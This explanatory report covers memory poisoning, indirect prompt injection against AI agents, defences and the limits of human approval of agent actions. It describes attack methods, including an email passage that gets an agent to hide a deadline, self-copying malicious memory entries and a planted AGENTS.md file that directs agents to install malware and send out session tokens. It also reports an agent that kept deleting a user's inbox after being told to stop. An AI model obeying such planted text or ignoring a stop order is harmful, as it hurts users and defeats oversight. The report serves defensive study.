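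Even after retrieving the planted text, the agent obeyed it at most about a quarter of the time, unless the attacker had refined it. That is far below the rates for MemGhost and for Pulipaka and colleagues' false memories. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues followed each planted claim with a relevant question, whereas Yang and colleagues counted every later task.

The agents in that comparison also started with empty memories. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations and mixed the four kinds of task, the agent obeyed the text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. An agent that someone has used for months may therefore be harder to corrupt than a new one. But attackers don't need the agent to obey every time, and with Memora it still obeyed in at least one later task in 45% of these runs.

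If an agent acts on a malicious note and then records what it did, the record also becomes a source of the same instruction. In Yang and colleagues' first tests, such copies were present in 18% to 40% of the later sessions that retrieved malicious text, depending on the memory system. With refined texts, the range was 37% to 63%. Deleting the original entry may leave these copies in place. The researchers suggest that several matching entries could also make the instruction look like an established rule.

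### From one agent to another

Companies often split work between agents, so that one reads a web page and writes a summary to a shared memory, and a second acts on the summary. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) traced planted instructions through such chains. Each instruction told the agent to send a report to an attacker's address and contained a unique code. Wang searched for the code to see whether an agent had met the instruction (exposure), written it to memory (storage), passed it to the second agent (relay) or sent it to the attacker (execution).

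The study covers 950 runs of five models, including 256 controls without an attack. In the web-page test, both agents in a chain used the same model. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat each stored, relayed and executed the instruction in all eight of their runs, and GPT-5-mini did so in three of 20. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the instruction out of the summary in all 40 of their runs, so the second agent never saw it. The second agent executed every instruction that reached it, so the outcome depended entirely on the agent that wrote the summary.

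A model that refuses to write down a planted instruction may still obey one that it finds in memory. When Claude Haiku read notes that GPT-4o-mini had written from a poisoned PDF, it carried out the instruction in two of three runs. Three runs are too few to establish a rate, and Wang calls the result a hypothesis. DeepSeek, by contrast, ignored planted instructions in all 24 runs where they were already in memory when the session began, but obeyed them in all eight where they arrived in a tool result.

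Wang used one kind of task, small or older models, and undisguised commands. Claude's perfect record also covers only instructions. A summariser that removes "send this to the following address" could still repeat a false claim about kettles, because its job is to report what a page claims.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant memories in other people's assistants. Yang and colleagues cite *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a warning that Microsoft's security researchers published in February 2026. Some websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft found that some of these requests also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, and counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. It did not show how many assistants complied. The technique combines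 both kinds of planted material, because the link carries an instruction that leaves a false or unearned claim in memory. Criminals seem to have been slower than companies to use it. An expert interviewed by O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, thought that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely.

Researchers disagree about whether propaganda sites shape what chatbots say. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, in 33% of its tests. NewsGuard believes the network publishes so much largely to influence chatbots. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots for *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to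 Kremlin-linked sites, mostly with a warning that the claims were disputed. They attribute the effect to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds hardly anything but propaganda.

The difference in method explains much of the gap. NewsGuard started from 15 falsehoods that the network was known to spread and wrote some of its prompts as a propagandist might, which would raise the rate. The explanations are also compatible. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, false passages succeeded when they crowded out true ones, and an obscure subject has few true ones to crowd out. Flooding the web with articles would therefore have the most influence on the narrow questions where Alyukov and colleagues saw the problem. Both chatbot studies tested systems from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages may not hold for current chatbots.

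### Defences and their costs

An operator can rank sources so that newer or more trusted documents come first. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking method that favoured recent documents and looked for signs that one document had replaced another. The method reduced the share of correct answers overturned by outdated documents, but only by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. This is a modest gain, since the share ranged from 17% to 91% in their main tests. The method also depends on document dates being accurate, and an attacker can forge them.

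Stating when a document stops applying worked much better. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 outdated documents and asked models about each as of two dates, one when it was still valid and one when it no longer was. Giving the models only the dates barely changed their answers. When the input stated when the old advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. For the shop, this would mean writing an end date on every policy page and keeping it correct, which takes staff time.

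Cross-checking means retrieving more documents or seeing whether independent sources agree. It makes each look-up slower and more expensive, and it fails when there is no independent source. For example, a shop has only one refund policy, and the web may have only one page about a small hotel.

An operator can also record where each memory came from. A note that the user's payment limit is $10,000 would have little credibility if it were labeled as coming from a stranger's email. Wang proposes tagging every entry with its writer and its source, but did not test this. The system would also have to keep the tags whenever it merges or rewrites its notes.

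Keeping a separate memory for each kind of work would contain some of the damage. When Yang and colleagues tested a shared memory, a text aimed at one kind of task also affected other kinds in four of the five systems, although less often. Expiry dates are a weaker protection against an entry that copies itself, because each copy would start with a new date. Both measures make the agent less useful, since it forgets or cannot reach things its user wanted it to know. Dash and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often the more readily an agent reads and writes its memory, so an operator has to give up some convenience for safety.

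Detectors built for planted instructions do poorly here. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one that scans incoming text missed 92% of MemGhost's emails. Another, which audits the agent's whole record of actions, missed 93% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40% on the Claude agent. Some defences also make agents worse at legitimate tasks. When Wang marked tool results as outside material, GPT-4o-mini completed 50% of its tasks instead of 63% and followed the planted instructions as often as before.

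A harness could also ask the user to approve each new memory. The user would get fewer prompts than if they had to approve every action, and could often tell at a glance whether a note about them is true. But when an agent checks email overnight, nobody is there to approve its notes, so the harness would have to hold them until morning and the agent would have to work without them.

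## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Planted instructions can work as soon as the agent reads them, whereas a false memory causes harm in a later session. For example, the refund agent could read instructions in the file attached to the kettle complaint and pay out $120 in the next step.

### Orders and data in one stream

The shop's instructions, the customer's message, the attached file and every tool result reach the refund agent's model as one sequence of tokens. The harness puts a marker before each part to show where it came from. The markers work only because the model learned in training to follow the text after some of them and to treat the text after others as material to work on. Nothing else in the model stops a sentence in an attachment from influencing the agent's next action.

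Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form entry to the database separately, so the database never runs the entry as a command. Today's language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they process the operator's instructions and the files they read in the same computation.

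A prompt injection is direct when the person using the system types the attack, and indirect when somebody else hides it in a page, file, email or tool result. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising this distinction. Indirect injection is the bigger problem for agents because the user has done nothing wrong and may never see the text.

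### One attack, step by step

One of Dziemian and colleagues' test scenarios involves an assistant that manages email.

1. The user asks whether there is anything urgent in the inbox.
2. The agent requests the latest messages, and the harness returns them. One warns of a contract deadline. Another looks like marketing but contains a passage addressed to the agent, which tells it to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary.
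3. The agent follows the passage and requests the tool that marks emails as read. The harness runs the request, because the user allows the agent to do this.
4. The agent writes a normal-looking summary of the other messages.

The user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect the agent. The planted action was close to the agent's ordinary work, so a rule that blocks unusual tools would not have stopped it.

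### The competition

This scenario comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, which sells security testing for AI. The UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, helped with it. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 gave the agent tools such as email or online shopping, 15 involved coding, and eight had the agent operate a computer through screenshots.

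To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide it from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply revealed any sign of it. By this standard, 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks still succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini in all 37.

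The agents took the harmful action more often than these rates suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second test in about 53% of those cases, which gives the overall rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5's reply passed the second test in only 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in about 2% of attempts. For a shop that sends refunds immediately, the 16% and 2% rates matter more, because the money has been paid even if the agent later admits the mistake.

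More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, though, larger models resisted attacks better. The researchers conclude that a company's training methods matter more than its model's capability.

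The attackers could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that criminals usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems too reassuring, because the rates are averages that include beginners' failed experiments, and a skilled attacker would do better.

The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template, with small wording changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who buys or copies a few strong attacks can therefore skip most of the trial and error that lowered the competition's average success rates.

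### Newer models

Gray Swan now repeats the competition with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds through August 2026 and a public bug bounty aimed at agents running in their commercial harnesses.

In July, Anthropic published results from a related benchmark in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. An attacker who got 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the lowest among other companies' models, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

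Astra, OpenAI's next model, did much better than Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 15-attempt rates of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol on a larger set of 1,810 attacks. Sol scored 20.0% on the July set, so the larger set was probably harder, and comparing Astra's 8.5% directly with Opus 5's 2.0% would probably overstate the gap between them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The smaller Haiku 5.5 resisted injection less well than the larger models in its family on a Gray Swan benchmark. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) notes that most of Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness was in operating graphical interfaces.

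Companies' own tests can produce very different results from Gray Swan's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists the success rates of indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the smaller Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On Gray Swan's July benchmark the order was reversed, with 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A customer who chose Luna because of OpenAI's figures would have picked the model that did worst against Gray Swan's attacks.

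Other companies publish less. VentureBeat reviewed four developers' disclosures in spring 2026 and found that buyers could not directly compare any two of them. Google claimed that Gemini 3 was more resistant to prompt injection but gave no figure.

### How much the environment matters

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 also reports tests in which attackers refined their attacks over time. The percentages below are shares of attempts against models that reason before acting. The last column gives results with added classifiers that inspect what the agent reads and, in the browser test only, what it tries to do.

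| Environment | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40 scenarios) | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Operating a computer (14 scenarios) | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browsing the web (129 scenarios) | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% |

The rows show that one figure for a whole model can mislead. They do not prove that browsing is riskier than coding, because the attackers differ between rows. VentureBeat reported a sharper contrast for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, with all 200 attempts failing in a coding environment and 17.8% of single attempts succeeding in a graphical one.

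Newer models are not always safer. Without safeguards, 29.7% of browser attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, a highly capable Claude model from June 2026, compared with 0.93% against the less capable Sonnet 5.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

The formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, also gives an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in k independent attempts. The table applies it to the July benchmark.

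| Model | Measured, 1 attempt | Calculated, 15 independent attempts | Measured, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, most likely because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attack has a 14% chance of succeeding in 22% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.22 × 14%, or 3.1%. After 15 attempts, the attacker will have succeeded in about 90% of the vulnerable scenarios, or about 20% of all scenarios. Both figures match Sol's. The real pattern is surely more complicated, but any large difference between scenarios makes the rate after repeated attempts lower than the formula predicts. Rounding can't explain the gap for Opus 5, because even a single-attempt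 rate of 0.15% would give 2.2% after 15 attempts.

Anthropic's other tests show the same clustering directly. In the computer-use test, attackers made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded about 15 times in total against Opus 5. All of them were in one scenario, whereas they would have been spread over about nine if every scenario had been equally risky. In the coding test, about 45 successes fell in 13 of the 40 scenarios, compared with about 27 if the risk had been equal.

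The low average success rate is less reassuring for a user whose work resembles a weak scenario than for the average user. In the one computer-use scenario that failed, each attack attempt had about a 7.5% chance of success, 14 times the average rate. An attacker who kept trying there would nearly always succeed eventually. In the other 13 scenarios, none of the 200 attempts succeeded.

In an older test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The last figure would have been above 99% if the attempts had been independent, which shows that some scenarios resist many repeated attempts. Opus 4.5's rate in the public competition was only 0.5%, so choosing strong attacks raised the single-attempt figure about ninefold.

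Real attackers get fewer attempts at a given victim, because each attempt may expose them. But an attacker targeting users of a commercial agent can buy the same agent and practise on it first. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

### An agent that reads thousands of pages

Dziemian, the competition's lead organiser, argues in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026) that even a 0.5% success rate is serious, because deployed agents may process thousands of outside texts a day. That is true only to the extent that those texts contain attacks, and most web pages contain none. The success rate measures only how often an attack works once the agent has read it.

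Suppose, for illustration, that an agent reads 10,000 pages a month and one page in 1,000 contains an attack designed for it. The agent then encounters ten attacks a month. If each attack has a 0.2% chance of working, there is about a 2% chance that at least one succeeds each month. If each has a 3.1% chance, the monthly chance rises to about 27%.

A single user might accept the 2%, but a company with 1,000 such agents would expect about 20 successful attacks a month and would not know which agents they had hit. The harm per attack also matters. An agent that compares hotel prices might recommend the wrong hotel, while one with access to a company's files could send them to a stranger.

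The share of pages that contain attacks will also change. One planted page can affect every agent that reads it, so attackers have more reason to write such pages as more people use agents to browse. A rise in the number of attacks could then cancel out a fall in their success rate.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Some companies already use injections for marketing, as with the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found. In October 2026, the security firm Forever Security found a more dangerous case, a malicious file named AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder.

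Programmers use files with that name to give coding agents standing instructions about a project. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, this one looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install a malicious software package and send out session tokens, which let their holder act as the logged-in user. Forever Security stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. Its researchers later reproduced the attack with both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code.

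They could not determine how the file got there. They suspect that a compromised website made the browser download it, which some sites can do without the user clicking anything. The user would then only have to start an agent in that folder.

This attack didn't need clever wording, because agents are supposed to follow AGENTS.md files. A filter that looks for instructions would also flag every legitimate AGENTS.md file. The firm's researchers argue that there is no bug for the companies to patch, and advise users not to run agents in the Downloads folder. A harness could also ignore instruction files in folders that the user has not marked as trusted, although a file copied along with someone else's project would still be a risk.

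### Training models to resist

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model, collect the attacks that work and train the model to ignore them while still finishing the user's task. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it trained by rewarding successful attacks. On OpenAI's test of indirect injections, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. That test consists of GPT-Red's attacks, so part of the improvement could come from Astra's familiarity with one attacker's methods. The smaller improvement on Gray Swan's benchmark, from 27.0% to 8.5%, is probably a better guide to how well Astra would resist other attackers.

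Collecting more attacks does not always produce a stronger model. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* described an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with attacks that neither had seen.

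| Tool that supplied the training attacks | Successful attacks collected | Tasks hijacked after training, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 7,132 | 19 of 40 |
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 of 40 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence here and in two of the three other set-ups the researchers tried. They think the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks, so the model saw thousands of examples but few kinds of attack, though they don't claim that this repetition explains the whole gap. The size of the gap is uncertain, since there were only 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them.

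Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo, a public test. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

Some agents trained to resist prompt injection learn to stop whenever a document looks odd, which defeats the attack but leaves the task unfinished. PIPETTE seems to avoid this, since the hardened Qwen model completed 65% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 62% before training.

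### Filters on what comes in and what goes out

A filter is a separate program that checks text before the agent reads it. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, discards any document it flags. In one of the PIPETTE experiments, PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected completed only 16% of the users' tasks under attack, compared with 58% for PIPETTE's agent. If PromptGuard discards a complaint because it contains a planted sentence, the refund agent also loses the order number and the photograph of the kettle.

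Anthropic's filters, which it calls probes, add a warning to the agent's input when they flag a passage, so the agent can still use the rest of the document. Their quality has varied a lot. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of a browser extension, an older set of safeguards reduced the attack success rate on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%.

One classifier can check what an agent reads, and a second can check what it requests. Anthropic's auto mode uses both, so an attack has to get past two checks. In the browser test of Opus 5, none of 1,290 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. Attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so the strength of this evidence depends more on the number of scenarios, which was 129. With that many, attacks could succeed in as many as 2% of scenarios and the test could still, by chance, record no successes.

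The protection also depends on how a company gets access to the model. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic's low rates of successful browser attacks for Opus 4.8 applied to its own products, and that developers who connect directly to the model don't get the same safeguards. A shop that builds its own refund agent should therefore estimate its risk from the rates without safeguards, unless it adds some itself.

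### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, to compare Anthropic's coding agent with OpenAI's. The firm wrote 72 scenarios, which it withheld from Anthropic, and tried each ten times, for 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have stolen data, committed fraud or tricked the user into giving up a password.

| Agent and mode | Attack success rate |
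|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| The latest Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence of how well auto mode works. If the 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. OpenAI's automatic review stopped more attacks in this test, cutting successes from about 137 to 42.

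Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not in the comparison. This could have made the test harder for the Claude models that were, since they may share its weaknesses, or easier, if Anthropic had since trained those weaknesses away. The attacks did not adapt to the models under test, and Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension. Anthropic acknowledges that OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review by the time the results appeared. The test also predates GPT-6 Astra.

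The result is consistent with the Gray Swan benchmark, where Claude models also did much better than Sol, but it does not show that the Claude agents are immune. In Anthropic's own test, 3.70% of the browser attacks written by professional attackers succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards.

### Designs that limit a misled agent

Another approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and restrict what they can achieve. CaMeL, a design that researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The second reads the emails and web pages but has no tools and can only return values such as a date or a name. Ordinary software runs the program and checks where each value came from before allowing an action.

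In the inbox example, the program would fetch the emails, have the second model rate how urgent each one is, and list the urgent ones. The planted passage could make the marketing email look urgent, but it couldn't cause the deadline email to be marked as read, because the program has no step that does this. If the second model rated each email separately, the passage couldn't affect the deadline email's rating either.

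CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The loss is hard to avoid because the first model has to set the plan before any data is read. It can't plan for a request such as "do whatever the plumber's email asks", because the steps depend on what the email says. In Anthropic's terms, CaMeL makes an agent more like a workflow, which takes away some of the freedom that made the agent useful. CaMeL also can't correct a false value, such as a wrong price on a web page.

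Meta's Rule of Two, also from 2025, is a guideline for deciding which agents can work unsupervised. Unless a person or another reliable check supervises it, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted text, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 similarly warns that injections are especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user.

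The refund agent has all three properties, since it reads strangers' complaints, looks up orders and pays out money. To follow the rule without a supervisor, the shop could take away the payment tool and have the agent draft refunds, but someone would still have to release them. The shop could instead let the agent read only a form with fixed fields, but this removes most of what customers want to explain along with most of the untrusted text. The rule therefore prevents agents from doing some whole jobs alone, a limit that a benchmark score would not capture.

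Dziemian and colleagues also recommend such designs, because attacks that work across many models suggest that training alone will not be enough. Training and filters still reduce how often the limits are needed, and they protect tasks for which nobody has found a workable design.

### Whether anyone can solve it

After the Opus 5 results, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the model's near-immunity a big deal because OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) reports a similar doubt from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), stating that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case. He adds that developers are getting much better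 at blocking it in specific cases.

A reader of his blog objected that the paper behind this claim concerned jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and proved nothing about injection. The reader accepted that models that take in a single stream of tokens may always be confusable, but thought other architectures might not be. This seems logically right, because a proof about today's models would not cover a model that processed instructions and data separately.

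Another reader replied, drawing on communication theory, that no filter can catch every planted instruction because two parties who share information can always hide a message from a third. That is a good reason not to rely on filters alone. But it does not follow that the model must obey a hidden instruction it has decoded, or that the harness must carry out the resulting request.

The disagreement is partly about what would count as a solution. One standard is that a model never follows planted text. No finite set of tests can establish this, and Dziemian and colleagues cite Nasr and others (2025), who found that adaptive attacks defeated defences with reported attack success rates of zero. A narrower standard is that planted text cannot cause a particular harm. Ordinary software can already guarantee this in some cases, for example by giving an agent no payment tool, so that it cannot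 pay anyone whatever it reads.

A new architecture would also need someone to decide which text belongs in the instruction channel. Even if a model separated instructions from data perfectly, the malicious AGENTS.md file would have been a problem, because a harness that treated the file as trusted because of its name would have put it in that channel.

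## What human reviewers catch and miss

Meta's Rule of Two calls for a person or another reliable check to supervise an agent like the shop's. To review the refund agent's payments reliably, a clerk needs time to look at each one, enough knowledge of the shop's rules to recognise a wrong one, a clear view of what the agent is about to do, and the power to stop it.

### Time, knowledge, sight and authority

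Human reviewers often run out of time to check an agent's actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve every action of a simulated agent spent about eight seconds on each. At that pace, a session with 300 prompts would require 40 minutes of approvals. Many users opt out of reviewing each action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, including 80 in which users had let the agent act without asking. Of the 16 participants in a study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

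Even with plenty of time, a reviewer has to know the subject. Anthropic found in its Claude Code usage data that people who know the field they are working in succeed more often with the agent and recover more easily from errors, and that this knowledge matters more than programming skill. In software, automatic tests can make up for some of what a reviewer doesn't know. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with law, where only a qualified practitioner can check the work.

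Even an expert can't judge what an approval prompt leaves out. Many prompts show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some prompts that show even less, such as "Allow this action?" with no context.

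A reviewer who spots a problem must also be able to stop the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Like the Replit freeze, her order was only text addressed to the model. Reviewers can also lack effective authority when the software works properly. If the shop rewards its clerks for fast refunds, they can refuse a payment but have a reason not to.

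### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it measured how well people review single commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

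The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
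| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic's usage data show a similar pattern. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

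An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were bad. In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, so it too would approve nearly everything in a normal session. Only a test with known bad commands can measure how many of them a reviewer catches, so the experiment matters more than the usage figures.

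### What the study can support

With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. It is open to doubt because the testers' situation may differ from ordinary work and because of who ran the comparison.

The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have reasonably assumed that nothing in the test environment could do real damage and approved a command they would have refused on their employer's database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was meant to be obvious. Both should have made them more careful than a tired programmer late in the day.

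Anthropic doesn't report how often testers blocked harmless commands, or how it chose the dangerous ones. If it chose mostly the kinds of command the classifier is built to stop, the 89% would be too high. The company was also about to change its product based on the result, and it benefits when agents run longer without interruption.

Fatigue may explain only part of the fall from 17% to 5%. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts in an hour, so they are more likely to reach 50, and they would probably miss more dangerous commands from the start. Randomly choosing when each tester saw the dangerous command would not entirely solve this, since slow testers might never reach a command placed late in the sequence.

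Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is much weaker evidence. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill and in how risky their work was. The rates also depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. If each mode produced ten seriously harmful sessions, but the system flagged about 160 manual sessions and 420 auto-mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% despite equal harm. No person graded the sessions, and the grading model may apply the same standard of harm as the classifier.

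The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that people who approve one command after another will miss most of the rare dangerous ones, and that an automated check is much better at catching them. The gap, 13.6% against 89%, is so large that it would probably remain in a fairer test, though it might be smaller. The study did not test people who review one important change to a system they know well. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

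Willison accepts that constant approval prompts don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, which are based on a separate test.

### An independent experiment with everyday tasks

Yan studied a similar question about people outside the software industry in an experiment independent of Anthropic, though it was not a replication. In August 2026, 113 US residents supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, appointments and a trip to the airport. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

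One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a Claude model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant to decide. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Time per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 142 s | 59.6% |
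| The model, then the user | 10.0 | 120 s | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 129 s | 39.6% |

People blocked far more here than in Anthropic's test. They faced 18 prompts instead of dozens or hundreds, each in plain language, and supervision was their whole task. More than a third of the actions were also out of bounds, so refusing was normal. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Most participants were happy for the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. If that action is excluded, the first group's blocking rate rises to 68%.

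Showing people fewer prompts did not make them stricter. In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, along with three necessary ones, and participants approved 46% of the unrequested ones. If the model had blocked these actions instead of referring them, it would have stopped all seven, but also the three the user needed. In the third group, people chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They felt as much in control as the other groups, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of how well they are protected.

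Yan worked alone, the session lasted about 11 minutes, and no participant risked real money. Yan also recruited extra people for the third group after the random assignment, so comparisons with that group are less reliable. Even so, the first group's result makes it hard to treat 13.6% as a general measure of human attention.

### Automation bias and fatigue

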